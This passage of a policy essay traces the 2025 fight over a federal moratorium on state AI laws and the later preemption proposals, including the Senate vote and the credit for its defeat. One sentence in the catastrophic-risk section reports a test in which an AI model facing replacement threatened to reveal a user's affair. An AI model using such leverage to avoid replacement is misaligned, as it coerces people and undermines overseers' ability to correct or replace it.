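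*In Deep Trouble*, CDT's report on the survey (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), found that 79 percent of these students, or about 12 percent of all those surveyed, said the deepfake showed a student. The report also scaled the 15 percent up to 2.3 million public high school students, presumably the source of the letter's "millions". But this is an estimate of how many students had heard of an incident, and hundreds at one school could have heard of the same one, so the survey doesn't measure the number of victims. It does show that the problem had reached many schools by 2024, and *AP report* (Hollingsworth, 2026) described it as still growing.

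The letter's evidence on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, was thinner. It was mostly press reports and material from Common Sense Media, one of the groups that led the letter. Encode's public statement warned of "AI-driven scams exploiting vulnerable seniors", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, but gave no numbers.

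Supporters of the moratorium replied that existing laws already covered these harms. This is convincing for many scams, because fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, although the 40 attorneys general feared losing specific state laws against automated phone scams. The reply is less convincing for deepfakes, because the Take It Down Act dealt with the publication of sexual images, but some states had also banned using AI to make them, as the Institute for Family Studies pointed out. It is weakest for companion chatbots, because a rule on what a chatbot may say to a child is a rule about AI, and it is hard to see which older law would achieve the same thing.

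### States as laboratories, and the power of California

Opponents also argued that states should be free to try different policies so that Congress and other states could learn from them. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) gives the example of a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the law. Local officials are also often the first to hear complaints when a school or landlord uses a new system badly.

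Supporters of the moratorium did not think state-by-state regulation suited a technology sold nationally. Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, objected that AI "spans state lines". Many were particularly worried about California, whose market is so large that companies may apply its rules everywhere. People in other states would then live under laws made by legislators they could not vote out. Critics of the moratorium strengthened this argument when they said that companies could cope with a patchwork of state laws by following the strictest ones.

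Winters and Weiland answered that Republican states were regulating too. States that Trump won in 2024 accounted for 136 of the 219 AI bills signed in 2025, or 62 percent, and California ranked only twelfth. Still, the number of laws is a crude measure of influence, because one California law on the largest AI developers could easily matter more to the rest of the country than a dozen laws elsewhere on how state agencies use AI.

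The Senate text was poorly suited to restraining California. Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money, which put the most pressure to comply on poorer and more rural states. BEAD money is allocated based on the homes and businesses that lack good internet access, so a sparsely populated state could receive about as much as a large, rich one.

Obsolete's shares, 22 percent of Montana's budget and 0.3 percent of New York's, appear to be based on two different definitions of a budget. The table shows the shares recalculated from the grants in Internet for All's *State Allocation Totals* and the 2024 spending figures in KFF's *Total State Expenditures by Fund (in millions)*. A state's general fund is roughly the part of its budget that does not come from federal grants, borrowing or earmarked revenue.

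| | Montana | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BEAD grant | $629 million | $665 million |
| As a share of general fund spending | 23% | 0.7% |
| As a share of all state spending | 6.3% | 0.28% |

The 22 percent figure matches the grant's share of Montana's general fund, while the 0.3 percent figure matches its share of New York's total spending. Measured the same way for both states, the grant was 22 to 32 times as large a share of Montana's budget as of New York's, compared with about 70 times on the original figures. It was also a one-off grant, so comparing it with a single year's budget makes it look larger than it was. Still, Montana would have found it much harder to turn down the new money than New York, which could have done so fairly comfortably.

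Many of the states under the most pressure were Republican, and some had few plans to regulate AI, so the offer would have been more tempting to them. California and New York could have declined it and kept their laws. If Montana had accepted, and the moratorium's supporters were right that companies design their products to meet the strictest state's rules, Montanans would have lived under California's rules while their own state could not enforce its own.

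### Ten years, in a budget bill

Amodei thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". The 17 Republican governors made a similar point, writing that AI would alter industries, jobs and ways of life during the decade in which states would be barred from regulating it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the speed of change. He told the Hard Fork podcast that a patchwork of state laws would "probably be a real mess", and that the technology could overtake rules that took years to write. He still wanted some guardrails, preferably adaptable ones aimed at risky capabilities. This is a reasonable argument against detailed regulation at any level of government, but it does less to support a ten-year moratorium, which events could also overtake. Congress could have repealed the moratorium early,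 but senators could have filibustered an ordinary repeal bill, which they could not do to the moratorium itself.

Another reason to object to the use of a budget bill was the lack of scrutiny. The governors accused Congress of "burying" the provision "without a thoughtful public debate", and the House had passed it only 11 days after its text first appeared. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, called it "so very clearly a policy proposal" that he had not expected it to survive the Byrd rule. The parliamentarian's approval resolved the procedural question but did not make up for the lack of debate.

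### Catastrophic risk

Neither side said much about the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the Terminator films, but her main complaint was about states' rights. Amodei came closer to the subject when he described a test in which one of Anthropic's models, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a user's affair.

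This is surprising, because state laws on such risks were probably one of the moratorium's main targets. TechNet had specifically asked for a pause on laws about frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz had asked for an end to state "restrictions on model development". According to Obsolete, SB 1047, the California safety bill that Encode co-sponsored in 2024, had likely been a major inspiration for the preemption campaign. Other states were considering bills too. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as barring the release of models that pose certain risks and requiring companies to report safety incidents. In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill to require outside audits of AI developers.

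Encode had worked on laws like SB 1047, but it and its allies campaigned on deepfakes and chatbots instead, probably for tactical reasons. States were already enforcing laws that protected identifiable victims of sexual deepfakes, while no state yet had a law like SB 1047 in force for the moratorium to block. An anti-trafficking charity or a Christian family group could also sign a letter about children's safety without taking a view on whether AI might one day escape human control.

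## The 99–1 vote, its causes and the later attempts

On the morning of 30 June 2025, the moratorium looked likely to pass. Marsha Blackburn, until then its most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, had agreed with Ted Cruz the day before on a five-year version that was supposed to exempt laws protecting children and artists. She also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

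Cruz needed Blackburn because the count was close. The moratorium was already in the bill, so its opponents needed a majority to remove it. Axios pointed out that if all 47 Democrats voted to do so, four Republicans would have to join them. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium, and Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. With Blackburn on his side, Cruz could have lost all three and still won, because an amendment fails on a tie.

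### How the deal collapsed

In its analysis, published on Sunday evening, the Institute for Law and AI argued that the exemptions would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, Transformer reported. Encode and its allies made the same argument in their letter to the Senate that day.

A separate campaign began on the right. The fullest account of it is Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Mike Davis phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and asked to take over the first hour of Bannon's show, War Room. Bannon had assumed that a compromise Blackburn accepted would satisfy his audience. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". They and their guests spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty" and urging listeners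 to contact their senators.

Davis said afterwards that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. That is only about 90 per senator, and both ARI and Issue One reported mobilising many more people. But Bannon's listeners were mostly Trump supporters and all called within a day.

Bannon also spoke to Blackburn that morning. He says he told her that his audience would back her and that she did not have to compromise. By 2 p.m. a technology lobbyist had heard that she would try to remove the moratorium. Bannon announced at about 6 p.m. that she had abandoned the deal, and she confirmed it two hours later. Her office has since disputed that Bannon persuaded her.

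*US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduced her statement that the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law before it blocked state laws, so she was not rejecting preemption itself.

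Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts had already introduced an amendment that day to remove the whole provision, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cantwell had worked with Blackburn before, on 18 June, when they held an online discussion of the moratorium with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Now the two introduced the same amendment together, and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, signed on. With Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins, the opponents had their four Republicans.

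At about 10 p.m., Cruz told a reporter that "the night is young". He said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Supporters of the moratorium hoped the president would endorse it publicly, and there was a rumour that he would do so at 1 a.m. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Trump made no statement.

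The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a "vote-a-rama", the long session in which senators vote on many amendments to a budget bill. They had already held at least 45 votes, the most in any such session, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

### Why the margin was so large

Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz withdrew the compromise before the vote, which left senators to vote on the ten-year version still in the bill. He urged them to remove it and voted to do so himself. He complained that "outside interests" had opposed a deal that could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He also admitted that a lot of senators wanted to avoid a vote on the question, as The Hill reported in a passage quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

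Fifty-two Republicans voted to remove the moratorium, 48 more than its opponents needed. Yet Nguyen says that the morning before, there seemed to be enough Republican votes to pass it. Once it was going to lose, senators had little to gain by voting for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in his post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Neil Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, said the roll call was not a real vote and was meant to save face. This seems right, and Cruz's vote is hard to explain otherwise. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption.

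Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and it is unclear why. StateScoop noted that he opposed the bill's deep cuts to Medicaid and had just announced that he would not run for re-election. Opposing the bill does not explain his vote on this amendment, because Paul also planned to vote against the bill, according to The Washington Times (2025), and he voted to remove the moratorium. Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. If so, his vote had nothing to do with AI. Or he may have wanted to leave an unpopular provision in a bill he hoped would fail, but that is a guess.

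### Who deserves the credit

Encode says on its website that it built the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Journalists gave several explanations that month, and most did not mention Encode.

| Account | Main explanation | Names Encode? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios | A "flood of opposition" from state officials, unions, religious groups and more than 100 consumer and children's groups | No |
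| Associated Press | A campaign by "a constellation of conservatives" | No |
| Nguyen, in The Verge | Pressure from Bannon and Davis | No |
| Transformer | Organising by Encode, ARI, the Institute for Law and AI and others, along with calls from Bannon and Davis | Yes |

The account in The Verge relies heavily on Bannon and Davis, who had reason to exaggerate their role. But Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists also told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode and had signed its letter on the Monday, said that events "basically went down" as Bannon and Davis described. He had no obvious reason to credit Bannon instead of his own allies.

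The accounts are easier to reconcile if Blackburn's change of mind is separated from the collapse of Republican support that followed. She had accepted the deal when she thought it protected Tennessee's musicians and children, and she abandoned it a day after lawyers argued that it did not. She said on Tuesday that there were "problems with the language". In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, an article published by her office, she again cited the ELVIS Act as an example of what states were doing while Congress had not acted.

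The legal objection therefore seems the best explanation for her decision. The Institute for Law and AI deserves most of the credit for finding the flaw, and Encode and its allies deserve some for publicising it in a letter whose signatories included music groups, a constituency important to Blackburn. It is harder to say how much the letter added, because the analysis, the letter and Bannon's call all came within about a day. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators reject 10 year ban on state level AI regulation*, also described pressure on her from both left and right. Bannon's support probably made it easier for her to break an agreement that the president liked, whether or not it changed her mind.

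The populists probably mattered more to the other Republicans. Encode could organise a letter from more than 130 groups, but it could not contact the president directly. If Trump had endorsed the compromise at 1 a.m., some Republicans might have stayed with Cruz, and only one of the four needed to change sides for the amendment to fail. But Trump had other reasons to keep quiet. He wanted the whole bill finished by 4 July, and Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in. The House eventually passed the bill by only 218 votes to 214.

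The moratorium's supporters made it easier to organise against by asking for so much. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued in a statement that it failed partly because it "threatened to strike so many laws important to voters". Tying it to broadband added to the opposition. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), Republican opponents were worried about internet grants as well as their states' AI laws. Organising also mattered, and Encode and ARI could recruit musicians, anti-trafficking charities and conservative legislators because each had something to lose under the moratorium.

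### Whether it was a victory for AI safety

Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to compromise when she thought that child-safety and artists' laws were exempt. The newsletter argued that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would probably have passed. Safety groups had won because more powerful groups happened to want the same thing, and could not count on that happening again.

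Mowshowitz was glad the moratorium had failed but thought the debate had been terrible. He wrote that the opposition that defeated it had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, although he presumed such worries had some influence in the background. He also distinguished between stopping a bad bill and passing a good one. Opponents of a bill can use every objection that might win over a few senators, even if those objections have little in common, whereas supporters of a law have to agree on what it should do.

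Revanur made a similar point about common enemies, but she told 80,000 Hours that the other side was divided too. Industry groups, trade associations and the White House disagreed about how much regulation to accept in exchange for preemption, so they had not made an offer that would split the coalition. As long as neither side could pass a federal law, the states could keep passing their own, which suited Encode more than it did the companies.

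Encode had its own demands for a federal law. Revanur wanted it to go further than the laws in California and Illinois, and to give enough resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. She said that opponents of preemption would not negotiate unless Congress offered something stronger than the states already had.

### The defence bill and the executive order

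In the autumn of 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to revive preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, with Trump's support. He gave up in early December, conceding that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that the coalition of child-safety groups, populists, safety advocates and left-wing politicians had "held strong". Scalise and Cruz had once again united their opponents by trying to override state laws without a meaningful federal standard.

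Industry seemed to be learning from this. Late in the fight, Nathan Leamer, whose group received money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a federal framework that, according to Transformer, people would have considered too broad six months earlier.

Encode's contribution to this second defeat is hard to establish. Transformer did not name Encode. Revanur referred in May 2026 to "our third preemption rodeo", and Billen's monthly calls probably helped the coalition respond quickly, but most of the evidence comes from Encode itself.

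On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the part of the money not spent on building networks. Cruz had earlier failed to get the Senate to use broadband grants in this way.

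Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. A president can order the Justice Department to sue a state, but a court has to decide whether the state's law is invalid. This made the executive order difficult to fight for a coalition that had won by lobbying Congress. EPIC also opposed each of the administration's later moves. On its website, Encode claims credit only for defeating "congressional attempts" at preemption, which seems fair.

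The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

Colorado had already scaled back its AI Act by then. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the act, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado legislators had amended the act before, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. But a state can weaken its own law under federal pressure even if Congress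 never votes for preemption, and the coalition had less influence over that than over Congress.

### The Obernolte–Trahan proposals

The most serious offer was a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

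Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also covered incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

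This proposal was more awkward for Encode than the moratorium. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Encode had helped pass. Most laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots concern how people use AI and would presumably have survived. The draft therefore came close to the scenario Transformer had warned about, in which Congress targets the safety laws and the coalition's other members have less to lose.

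Encode had begun opposing the proposal while Trahan was still negotiating it. Encode, ARI, Demand Progress, Public Citizen, the youth group Design It For Us and a local chapter of the progressive group Indivisible supported a petition to her from Massachusetts voters. The petition had more than 3,800 signatures when the groups announced it, according to a statement Encode published. Billen warned that freezing state laws would leave "children, families, and workers more vulnerable to harm from AI". This argument was stronger against the 2025 moratorium than against the draft Trahan eventually published, although ARI and other critics thought the draft's preemption clause would reach further than its sponsors intended.

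The petition had no conservative sponsors, but that may only be because its target was a Massachusetts Democrat. Other safety groups also rejected the draft after its release. Carson called preempting state laws a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said the draft did not justify preventing states from passing their own safeguards. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At least a large part of the coalition could evidently still oppose a bill with real safety rules. It is less certain that conservatives and child-safety groups would have fought as hard as in 2025, because the draft never came to a vote.

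On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the June draft. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. The bill would thus leave most of the coalition's laws unaffected but restrict the kind that Encode had spent two years trying to pass.

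Trahan has since moved towards the coalition's position. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, she called for "floor preemption", under which state laws would stay in force if they protected people more than the federal law. This would answer Carson's complaint that the June draft turned the existing minimum into a maximum. It would also give companies much less of what they wanted, since they could still face stricter rules in California or New York.

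As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Trump would normally have to sign any bill Congress passes. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are rewriting it and have not settled who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than a federal one. That could be difficult to judge if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but exempted more companies.
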